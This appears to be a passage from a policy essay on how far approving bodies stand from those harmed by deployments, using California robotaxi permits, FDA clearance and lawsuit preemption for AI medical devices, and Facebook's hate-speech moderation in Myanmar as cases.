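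Seventeen days after the outage, one of the commission's judges asked the companies and the city how the stalled cars had affected emergency services. San Francisco replied by asking for rules requiring each company to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet size, consult local agencies about the plan, and join exercises to test it. The city had found that companies cooperate best when "a permitting decision is pending."

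### The expansion of August 2026

A permit decision was pending at the time. Waymo had asked the CPUC on 28 January 2026 to approve a much larger service area. The DMV had approved the expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the outage.

San Diego's transit agency, the Metropolitan Transit System (MTS), protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to San Francisco's outage. It also wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether robotaxis came to them. CPUC staff ruled that neither point was a proper ground for protest. They wrote that driving safety was a matter for the DMV and that local control belonged in the commission's separate process for writing new rules.

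Both answers followed the existing rules, but together they left no proceeding that could hear the protest before the expansion. San Diego's best evidence came from the outage, which happened after the DMV had made its decision, and the rulemaking would not finish before the cars could arrive. The DMV could still restrict Waymo later. It also adopted new rules for driverless cars in April 2026, although it had started drafting them before the outage.

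The CPUC considered what had happened in San Francisco before it made its decision. According to Electrek (2026), it suspended the application for further review. On 1 May, its staff asked Waymo how it would handle major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and how it would communicate with riders. Staff found that the answer responded to their request and approved the expansion on 14 August. Waymo could now charge for driverless rides in 18 counties, from Sonoma to San Diego.

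The application record also shows how well supporters can present a deployment's benefits to an approving body. Staff received 29 responses in favour of the original application and two protests. The supporters included organizations of blind people, cycling groups, Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several chambers of commerce. Many had good reasons to want the service, but none would have to answer the emergency calls if the cars stalled. San Francisco's agencies did not protest this time, having put their case in the rulemaking instead.

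### The Track 1A decision

That rulemaking had begun in August 2025. In September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed its first set of rules, known as Track 1A. They covered exemptions for unusual vehicles, the return of suspended permits, disclosure of where the cars may drive, airport service, and the steps for adding a new type of car. They did not include the emergency plans San Francisco had asked for or settle whether stoppage data should be public.

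Cities and their agencies had commented on most of these subjects, so the proposal gives some indication of how much influence they have:

| Subject | What local agencies wanted | What the proposal did |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cars may drive | Public maps for pilot services too; the San Francisco County Transportation Authority also wanted advance notice | Required maps for driverless pilots, with updates one business day after the DMV approves a change |
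| Return of a suspended permit | A decision by the commission itself in most cases | Let staff decide, with an option to refer difficult cases |
| Expansion to new conditions | A new statement that the cars have 30 days' experience, for example before they use freeways | Required none |
| Airports | Written consent from the airport, in public | Required it |

The cities won publicity but gained real power only at airports, where a local body already had a right to refuse. Los Angeles's request about freeways soon looked prescient. The requirement might not have helped, though, because Waymo's freeway problems recurred after months of service, and 30 days of trouble-free driving would not have ruled them out.

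The rules were still pending at the end of October, when Uber and Lyft drivers, public employees and local officials rallied outside the commission to demand more local say (KQED, *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*). In early December, the commission voted 5–0 to expand robotaxi service at airports (Hale 2026, *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*). Airport service was part of Track 1A, so the vote probably adopted that package with changes. Baker had proposed that staff approve each new airport service, but Hale reports that the commission dropped its own approval step and kept the requirement for the airport's consent.

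### The freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Three had driven into a closed section of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame that week. Another had apparently tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which a patrol car slows all the traffic behind it.

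Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from driving into highway construction zones, but the problem returned. The DMV's order will remain in force until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo can still use ordinary streets in the meantime.

In San Diego, transport officials responded by renewing their demand for local control. They could also point to an incident at a trolley station, which Murga (2026) reported in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*.

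### Did it matter who was in danger?

The state acted within days when Waymos endangered freeway workers and got in the way of its highway patrol. But after the outage, it asked questions and then approved a larger territory. We would expect this difference if harm to a city's services affected the state less than harm to its own.

The agencies involved fit that explanation. The Highway Patrol, the DMV and Caltrans are all part of the California State Transportation Agency. Caltrans runs the freeways, so the workers near Burlingame were probably its own crews or contractors. An officer who sees a robotaxi dodge a traffic break can report it within the same branch of government that controls the permit, while San Francisco's fire chief has to persuade a different government.

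But the freeway incidents may have been more dangerous. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour has almost seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25, and people in a construction zone are often on foot. The freeway problem was also easier to remedy, because the DMV could take Waymo off the freeways and leave most of its service running, whereas no such simple restriction would have prevented cars from stalling in a citywide power cut. And Waymo had already had a chance in May to correct the freeway problem.

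The earlier cases help to separate the two explanations:

| Event | Who bore the harm or risk | What the state did | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with emergency crews, 2022–23 | San Francisco's fire crews and people who needed help | CPUC approved wider service | No restriction before the vote |
| Cruise car collides with fire engine, August 2023 | A city fire crew and a passenger | DMV had Cruise halve its fleet | 1 day |
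| Cruise car drags pedestrian, October 2023 | A pedestrian | DMV suspended Cruise's permits | 22 days |
| Power outage, December 2025 | San Francisco's dispatchers, fire crews and transit riders | CPUC asked questions, then approved a larger territory | 17 days to the first question |
| Freeway intrusions, November 2026 | Construction workers and the Highway Patrol | DMV barred Waymo from freeways | Days |

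The DMV acted the day after a Cruise robotaxi hit a city fire engine, though a state that cared mainly about its own people should have been slow to respond. In this small set of cases, the type of harm predicts the state's speed better than who bore it does. The state imposed restrictions after collisions and near-collisions, but not over blocked streets. The difference between agencies fits this pattern equally well, because the DMV imposed every restriction in the table, while the CPUC dealt with the complaints about blocked streets.

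A fairer comparison would involve the same type of incident, and the closest available is driving into construction zones. In 2023, San Francisco told the CPUC that Waymos had driven into zones on city streets where city employees were working and had ignored human traffic controllers. The commission approved the service without conditions on this point. Three years later, the same kind of mistake on freeways led to a ban. This suggests that it matters whose workers are at risk, but the cases also differ in other ways. City traffic is slower, different agencies made the decisions, and the freeway incidents had continued after a recall.

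The greater danger of the freeway intrusions therefore better explains the November order, and the state's closer connection to the people at risk may have made the order quicker. The state may still have misjudged the blocked streets. The harm from a late ambulance is harder to see, but the DMV's standard covers the risk of making an injury worse, so the department had grounds to take such delays seriously.

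### The case for statewide rules

Waymo and the CPUC have a reasonable case for keeping these decisions with the state. In its reply to the San Diego protests, Waymo argued that the commission's 2020 decision had already denied cities a veto over robotaxi services, because vetoes would create a patchwork of local rules. A service that covers 18 counties crosses many city limits, and even a ride from San Francisco to its airport crosses into another county. If each city along a route set its own hours, fleet limits and technical requirements, a company might have to plan its trips around the strictest of them.

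Local control would also give power to bodies with their own interests. San Diego's MTS regulates taxis, and in its protest it complained about damage to the taxi trade as well as blocked trolleys. A city that could refuse robotaxis might do so to protect drivers' jobs, which would hurt blind riders who want to travel alone and people whom safer cars might save from a crash. A state agency is more likely to consider riders in every city, and it can build technical expertise that few cities could afford. Cities can argue for better rules in the same rulemaking as the companies.

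The patchwork argument is a strong objection to a city veto, but it does not apply to much of what San Francisco asked for in February 2026. The city wanted the state to require emergency plans from every company, wherever it operated, and to let local authorities obtain data on stoppages. A single statewide rule could do both without subjecting companies to different technical standards in different cities. Only the emergency plans would vary locally, and they need to because San Francisco has different streets and fire stations from San Diego.

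### How harm reaches the state

The state learned about blocked streets early, but the information was poor. In 2023, the CPUC had to rely on the city's incomplete records, and the companies chose their own definition of a retrieval. The commission now receives detailed reports, but the city still cannot match them with its own emergency records. The state had a much better source of information about freeway intrusions because the Highway Patrol, a state agency, was one of the witnesses.

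*Money* barely links the harm to the approval. San Francisco bore the costs of the stalled cars, and no condition of Waymo's permits required the company to reimburse the city automatically.

*Political pressure* has worked faster on Waymo than on the state. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the company without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The mayor intervened again during the December outage. Such intervention may get a particular car moved, but it is a poor substitute for a permit condition and would be hard to rely on in an earthquake, when every city in the region might need help at once. Pressure on the CPUC has brought hearings and some disclosure, but no local veto outside airports.

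San Francisco could bring a *legal challenge*, but it first had to ask the CPUC to reconsider its own decision, and the approval stood. Limits on protests restricted challenges to later expansions even further. A transit agency in San Diego could not object to the policy behind a permit, although the commission had settled that policy years before the permit covered San Diego.

The harm bearer and the approving body clearly differ here, so whether there is a mismatch depends on what the state would have decided if it had borne the harm. More information alone would probably not have changed the vote in 2023, because the commissioners had heard the fire chief three days earlier. The city's position is better evidence. Waymo was then applying to serve little beyond San Francisco, so most of the riders who would benefit lived in or visited the city that would bear the harm. The city's agencies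 asked the state for data, gradual expansion and performance tests, but not for a ban on robotaxis. They may have given too little weight to riders, whom they did not directly represent, but their position suggests that a body that bore the harm would have approved the service with conditions. There was therefore probably a mismatch in 2023, and it affected the terms of the approval more than the decision to approve.

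## Approval that limits legal claims: medical devices

California's permits do not stop an injured pedestrian from suing a robotaxi company. For medical devices, however, one kind of federal approval bars most suits against the manufacturer, so the decision that allows a device into hospitals also limits what patients can do if it harms them. Few AI devices have this kind of approval. Patients can usually sue over the others, but hospitals and clinicians have to find out for themselves whether those devices work well on their own patients.

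### Three paths to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A device belongs in Class III if it sustains life or could cause serious injury and the lighter controls for the other two classes would not give enough assurance of safety. The Department of Justice explained in a court brief that these devices generally need *premarket approval*, which requires the manufacturer to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

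Most devices take a shorter path called *510(k) clearance*, named after a section of the original law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market and need not run a forward-looking trial on patients. The older device may have entered the market by resembling a still older one. Alshahrani (2026) reports in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that earlier research traced many AI devices through such chains to devices with no AI. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the *De Novo* path, which creates a new category that later devices can cite.

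Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices between September 1995 and June 2026:

| Path | What the manufacturer must show | AI authorizations | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Similarity to a device already on the market | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days |
| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days |

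The review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers 952 devices up to 2024. These times measure how long an application took, not how much work the FDA put into it. According to figures given to Congress in 1987, staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on a 510(k) clearance.

The list counts some products more than once, because a new version can need its own authorization. Alshahrani put the number of distinct devices at 1,195. Annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and three quarters of the total are in radiology. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices, or about eight for each of the 22.

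### How approval affects a lawsuit

Before 1976, states were largely free to supervise new medical devices as they saw fit. The Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) recounts how that changed after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, caused infections and deaths and led to thousands of lawsuits. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA control over new devices and barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A state that wants a stricter rule, or one suited to "compelling local conditions," can ask the FDA for an exemption, so the agency that approves devices also decides whether states may set different requirements.

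The Supreme Court treats legal duties enforced through lawsuits as state requirements, although the clause does not mention lawsuits. If a court makes a company pay because its warning was inadequate, the company in effect has a legal duty to give a better one. A patient's ability to sue therefore depends on whether the FDA has set a requirement for the device that the suit would contradict.

The leading case on 510(k) clearance is the Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). In October 1982, Medtronic notified the FDA that it intended to sell a new pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Within two months, the FDA found the lead equivalent to older ones, but cautioned that this was not an endorsement of its safety. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed three years later and she needed emergency surgery. The Supreme Court let her sue.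 It reasoned that the FDA reviews 510(k) devices for equivalence rather than safety, so it had not imposed any particular design that Florida law could contradict. Federal rules on manufacturing and labelling did not block her other claims either, because they applied to devices in general.

*Riegel* concerned a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure. The catheter had premarket approval, and its manufacturer could not change the device without the FDA's permission. The Supreme Court held that premarket approval bars state common-law claims that challenge a device's safety or effectiveness. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's rules, for example by making a device that differs from the approved version.

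The law is less settled for De Novo devices. The FDA usually attaches "special controls" to a new category, and a manufacturer could argue that these are the specific federal requirements that were missing in *Lohr*.

Only about one in 77 AI authorizations came through premarket approval, so the stronger bar on legal claims rarely applies to AI. Patients who want to sue still face practical obstacles, and they may not know that software played any part in their diagnosis. Alshahrani found that 399 of the authorizations were for imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and scanners, where the AI may be less visible to users than a separate program. A clinician has usually made the final decision, so the manufacturer can blame the clinician. The first claim may therefore be against the doctor or the hospital, neither of which cleared the device. The FDA pays nothing even if a suit against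 the manufacturer succeeds.

### Monsanto v. Durnell

In June 2026, the Supreme Court applied the reasoning of *Riegel* to pesticides in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The federal EPA had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was not likely to cause cancer and had approved the label without a cancer warning.

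The court ruled 7–2 that Durnell could not bring the claim, and the majority called *Riegel* "dispositive." Pesticide law has a preemption clause almost identical to the one for devices. Monsanto had to use the approved label until the EPA approved or required a change, so a state duty to add a warning would have differed from the federal requirement.

Durnell also argued that new evidence can make an approved label inadequate. The majority replied that the EPA "does not sit in an information-free silo." Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, anyone can petition the agency to change or cancel a registration, and courts can review a refusal. Reed Smith, a law firm that defends device manufacturers, stressed this part of the decision. For an AI device with premarket approval, the majority's reasoning suggests that a patient could not avoid the bar by showing that the software became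 less accurate after FDA review.

On the majority's reasoning, approval protects a company only on questions the agency has decided, and that limit matters for AI. The majority distinguished Durnell's claim from a 2005 case about a pesticide that had damaged crops. The EPA reviews whether a pesticide is safe but had not reviewed whether that one worked, so its approval did not settle the farmers' claims. In a 510(k) review, the FDA decides only whether two devices are similar, so *Durnell* does not undermine *Lohr*. Companies may still test this limit in court. Dechert, another law firm, advised companies with federally regulated labels, including device makers, to re-examine their litigation options.

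Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented. She argued that approval is evidence that a label meets the law's standard, but that an approved label can still fall short of it. In 1999, the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not mention that the product could leak. The next year, the agency penalized Monsanto because users who followed the label could get weedkiller on themselves.

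### Should approval bar the claim?

The argument from expertise, which the majority in *Riegel* made, is that the FDA weighs a device's effects on everyone who might use it, while a jury sees one person it injured. The patients a device saved do not come to court, so a jury may overlook them, much as critics say the FDA overlooks patients who die because a treatment was delayed or never approved. Large awards could then lead manufacturers to withdraw good devices.

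Supporters of the bar also want uniform rules. Untereiner (2007), a lawyer who testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee, argued that a single set of federal rules lowers the cost of doing business and makes it easier for small companies to enter a market. Uniform rules would also spare software companies from maintaining 50 state versions of a program.

The main reply is that expert judgement is only as good as the information behind it. Jackson argued that lawsuits encourage companies to keep looking for injuries their products cause. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents that a regulator never saw. The EPA's powers, which the majority listed, are useful only after somebody has noticed a problem and reported it to the agency. The expertise argument at most supports keeping juries from second-guessing a design. It does not justify leaving a patient uncompensated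 when she is injured by a device that benefits others, since a compensation fund could pay her without a jury's verdict on the design.

AI devices offer a rough test of the argument that lawsuits keep useful devices from patients. Nearly all of their manufacturers lack *Riegel*'s protection, yet annual authorizations grew more than eighteenfold in nine years. Exposure to lawsuits has evidently not closed the market. We can't tell how many more devices would have appeared without that exposure, and the risk may have seemed small because patients seldom know that AI was involved. Still, anyone arguing for extending *Riegel*'s protection to 510(k) devices would need better evidence that lawsuits have this effect.

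### One clearance, many hospitals

The FDA clears a device for the whole country, but the device can perform very differently in two hospitals. Suppose a program flags 90 percent of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who don't. In a specialist hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 90 patients with the disease and 90 without it, so half of its alarms are correct. In a general hospital where only 10 of every 1,000 have the disease, it flags 9 patients with it and 99 without it, so about 8 percent of its alarms are correct, and staff may learn to ignore them.

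In this example, the program's error rates are the same everywhere. In practice, they can also vary, because hospitals have different patients, scanners and record-keeping habits. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review that found that even AI programs with strong evidence before approval "frequently" do worse in varied clinical settings.

The best-known example is a model that the FDA had never cleared. Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records for many American hospitals, supplied the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the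 model scored the first higher only 63 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent.

At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospital stays. Of the patients it flagged, 12 percent had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

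Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so these results describe an earlier version. In later tests of that version, Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that its accuracy varied widely among nine hospitals in the same network. Kamran and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, found that it did little better than chance when they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In April 2024, the FDA authorized a different sepsis program, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo pathway.

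The Epic case complicates the idea that approvals improve when the approving body is closer to the harm. With no FDA review, each hospital decided whether to switch the model on and would have to deal with its missed cases and false alarms. Many still adopted it. A hospital can be close to a harm without noticing it. A missed case of sepsis looks like an ordinary death from infection until someone compares the alerts with the outcomes, and Michigan had researchers who could make that comparison.

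### Recalls and missing validation

Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024 in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Sixty, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled at least once. The total was 182 recalls, because some devices were recalled repeatedly and the researchers counted a recall once for each device it covered. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these.

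Most strikingly, companies began 43 percent of the recalls within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion that earlier research found for 510(k) devices in general. This pattern would fit with some faults appearing as soon as ordinary hospitals began to use the devices. It could also mean that AI companies detect faults sooner, which would be good news.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Large companies may also have more units in use and more staff looking for faults, so the comparison is weak evidence of whose devices are worse. The Department of Health and Human Services told Healthcare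 Brew that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

A second study weakens the link between missing validation and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. The raw difference was large:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
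|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The gap shrank once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study, and 3.7 percent if it had one. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. The raw figures call for caution partly because devices combining software with hardware were recalled far more often than software alone (12.1 percent against 2.1 percent), and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers' statistical method is designed to shrink weak effects towards zero, so it may understate a real effect.

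Together, the studies make it plausible that validation before clearance would prevent some recalls, but they do not establish how many. A recall also does not mean that a patient was hurt. Many recalls are corrections that leave the device in use, and a device whose errors go unnoticed may never be recalled.

Ren and colleagues also found that many problems arose in use. Of 31 devices that people reportedly used in ways the manufacturer did not expect, or failed to use as intended, 12 had been recalled. Reviewers in Washington can check a device's instructions, but they can't observe how staff at a particular hospital will respond to its alerts when tired.

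### Who checks the software after clearance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally has to submit it to the FDA again. This requirement suits a pacemaker lead better than a program that improves with new data. The FDA therefore lets the manufacturer of an AI device include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application. The plan states which changes the company expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they could bring. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* explains that if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

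These plans could reduce the problem of one clearance covering many hospitals, because they may let a company adapt a model to a particular site. They also let the company fix a fault quickly. But the FDA judges the later versions before they exist, and the company, which has a commercial interest in releasing each version, then decides whether it has passed the tests in the plan.

Some software needs no FDA clearance. Under a 2016 law, a program is not a medical device if it only supports a health professional's decision, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exception and said it does not intend to enforce device rules against some programs that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are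 met. Doctors may get useful tools sooner, but the policy relies on them to review the reasoning, which busy doctors may not have time to do.

Most of the remaining checking falls to hospitals. After the study by Lee and colleagues, the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* told health care leaders that they may want to watch validation more closely. The advice is sensible, but small hospitals will find it hardest to follow because they may have few cases of a disease and nobody to analyse them. If they don't detect a fault, they can't report it to the FDA's adverse-event database.

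Under the test for a mismatch, the FDA and the people who bear the harms are clearly different parties, and information about poor local performance often reaches the agency late. It is less clear that better information would have changed individual clearances, because the law requires the FDA to decide whether a device is substantially equivalent to an older one, and a disappointing result in one hospital may not bear on that question. Congress chose that standard, so it shares some of the responsibility. Lee and colleagues propose requiring forward-looking tests before clearance, or granting clearances that lapse unless the company supplies more evidence. The second proposal would suit AI better if that evidence had to come from several kinds of hospital, because the FDA would then learn about local performance while it still had a decision to make.

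### Europe's private certifiers

In the European Union, private companies certify most devices that need outside review. National governments authorize these certifiers, called *notified bodies*, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. Most diagnostic software now needs such a certificate. A certifier that is too strict may lose customers, which gives it a commercial reason to be lenient that the FDA doesn't have. But it doesn't share the FDA's immunity from damages claims, so people harmed by a device could have a better chance of recovering money from it.

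Courts tested that possibility after the scandal over Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company whose breast implants were used by hundreds of thousands of women around the world. PIP had filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had audited the company's quality system on visits announced in advance. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt, leaving the certifier as one of the few parties that could pay compensation.

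A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland, and her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In 2017, the court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left the question of when a certifier must pay a patient to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany later that year.

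Other claimants did better. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a certifier can in principle owe damages to patients. In 2021, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. These rulings came about a decade after the fraud became public, so the threat of damages probably did little to improve audits of PIP at the time, though it may make certifiers more careful now. The European Union's 2017 device regulation also requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

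European authorities also publish manufacturers' safety notices, and Ren and colleagues searched those from 18 countries for the AI devices on the FDA's list. Of 25 devices that appeared in the notices but not in American adverse-event reports, seven had been recalled in the United States, compared with 22 of 826 that appeared in neither. The study does not establish whether the notices came before the recalls, and a company may issue both when it finds a fault. But if the European notice sometimes comes first, the FDA could learn of a fault before any American hospital reports it.

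## Decisions made in another country: content moderation

Medical devices pass an outside review, even where the manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, but social media companies seldom face one. In most countries, Meta needs no permit to offer Facebook or to let an automated filter decide which posts stay up, so it is its own approving body. It approves a deployment when it launches Facebook in a country or changes how the filter works there. Any public regulator that supervises these decisions is usually in Meta's home country.

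The people harmed by content moderation may live on another continent and write in a language that few people at the company can read. The company can harm them by leaving up a post that calls for their deaths, or by deleting one that documents a crime against them. It faces few consequences for either mistake because it doesn't answer to voters, and Section 230, an American law from 1996, shields it from most claims over what its users post.

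### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and expulsion against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar thought that an estimate of more than 10,000 deaths in two months was conservative. Facebook's staff decided which posts about Muslims stayed online in a country where, according to a mission report quoted by Euronews (2018), "for most users Facebook is the Internet." They did not plan or order the campaign.

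None of those staff worked in Myanmar. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, put the number of users there at about 20 million in mid-2018. A year after the attacks began, Facebook had 60 reviewers who knew Burmese, or one for every 330,000 users. Worldwide, it was expanding its moderation team to 20,000 people for just over 2 billion users, or about one for every 100,000. Few countries needed reviewers more than Myanmar, but even the 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers Facebook planned to have by the end of 2018 would have given it only half the worldwide ratio.

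Local groups had been warning Facebook since 2012. In an April 2018 open letter, several of them criticized the company for relying on outsiders to find dangerous posts and for lacking a proper way to escalate emergencies. One person told BSR that Facebook seemed to have "outsourced the job to us."

The UN mission also warned Facebook about a post, which accused a human rights defender of betraying the nation by cooperating with the mission. Commenters called for him to be killed, and users shared the post more than 1,000 times. The mission reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that it did not break the rules. Facebook did not answer an email the mission sent to an official company address. It removed the post several weeks later, after the mission had gone through a personal contact at the company. Months afterwards, the mission found at least 16 copies still circulating,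 and by then the man had received multiple death threats.

Facebook did much more in 2018. It hired Burmese reviewers, and in August it banned 20 people and organizations, including the army's commander-in-chief. It also reported that its own systems had found 52 percent of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter, up from 13 percent two quarters earlier. That share does not measure how much hate speech remained. Facebook (2018) said it had acted on about 64,000 pieces of content in the country in the third quarter.

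The timing is fairly good evidence of a mismatch. Local groups had supplied much the same information for years, but Facebook stepped up its efforts after the press reported the open letter and members of Congress questioned its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. One of BSR's interviewees thought the company cared more about its reputation "on Capitol Hill" than about Myanmar. The delay may have had other causes. The scale of the killings had become clear by 2018, and the company had technical problems to solve, including incompatible Burmese fonts, though it could have hired people who read Burmese without solving them.

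Nobody knows how many lives better moderation would have saved. The UN mission called for independent research on how far Facebook posts had increased the violence, and BSR warned that attention to Facebook could distract from the responsibility of the army and government. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's review "anodyne," but even BSR concluded that Facebook's earlier efforts had fallen short.

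### Filters in languages with little training data

Facebook was also building AI tools to find hateful posts in Burmese. In principle, AI could solve the staffing problem by scanning every post in every language at little cost, but a filter must be trained on examples, and most languages have few. Many people also mix two languages in a sentence or write one in the other's script. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated safety systems, notes that most safety evaluations leave out such text.

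*LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a filter built for Singapore and gives an idea of how much accuracy can vary. Its developers simulated a shortage of data by having three language models label the training examples, after checking which models agreed best with six human annotators. They then tried several *encoders*, which turn a sentence into numbers that the filter can classify. The table gives F1 scores for three of them, which combine the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

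| Encoder | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 51.9 | 65.1 | 60.6 | 51.0 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 38.9 | 3.8 |

All three did worst in Tamil, which has tens of millions of speakers. With the Cohere encoder, the filter was mediocre in Chinese and practically useless in Tamil, so a company that tested it only in Chinese would have had no warning of how badly it did in Tamil.

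*A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) describes a recent test of the whole moderation system. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Human Rights Myanmar collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international law to permit or require a restriction. It waited a month to see which posts disappeared, reported the rest, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report. In the first month, 132 posts disappeared. Facebook removed only 3 of the remaining 100 after the reports and another 13 after the appeals, so 84 posts, or 36 percent of the original 232, stayed online.

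Most rejections of the group's reports came exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most rejected appeals came back after exactly 156 hours. Human Rights Myanmar said the system may have closed cases at a deadline without anyone assessing them, but batch processing could produce the same pattern. The sample was not random, and it left out the most dangerous posts because the researchers reported those immediately instead of watching them for a month. When a post was deleted, the researchers couldn't tell whether AI, a human reviewer or its author had deleted it.

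More than a third is a high failure rate, but it does not prove that Facebook neglects Burmese in particular, since nobody ran the same test in English. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) compared languages on Twitter in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using tweets posted before Elon Musk bought the company. From the 375 million public tweets of one day in September 2022, they sampled 540,000 in eight major languages, and three native speakers labelled each one. Five months later, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online. Removal rates did not clearly differ by language, though the study could have detected only large differences.

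So most of the neglect had little to do with distance. Twitter barely distinguished hateful tweets, even violent ones, from harmless tweets, but it was 29 percentage points more likely to remove a scam than a neutral tweet. Scams may be easier to recognize. They may also hurt the company's business more, whereas divisive posts often keep people on a platform. A company can be as little affected by harm in its own country as by harm abroad.

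Borders and languages seem to matter more for staffing. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which AI ranks tweets and human moderators check those at the top. With the reported numbers of moderators, this system would have prevented a meaningful share of exposure to hate in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Spanish and Portuguese have plenty of training data, so better AI alone would not close that gap.

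Human reviewers are important because hate speech is rare, so a filter can produce many false alarms, like the diagnostic program in the general hospital. In the study, about 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful. If a filter caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, four fifths of its removals would be mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 3 percent in a language it handled less well, 93 percent of its removals would be mistakes. None of the systems Tonneau and colleagues tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, could catch most hate without many false alarms, and they did particularly badly in non-European languages. Newer models may do better, but even the human annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as hate.

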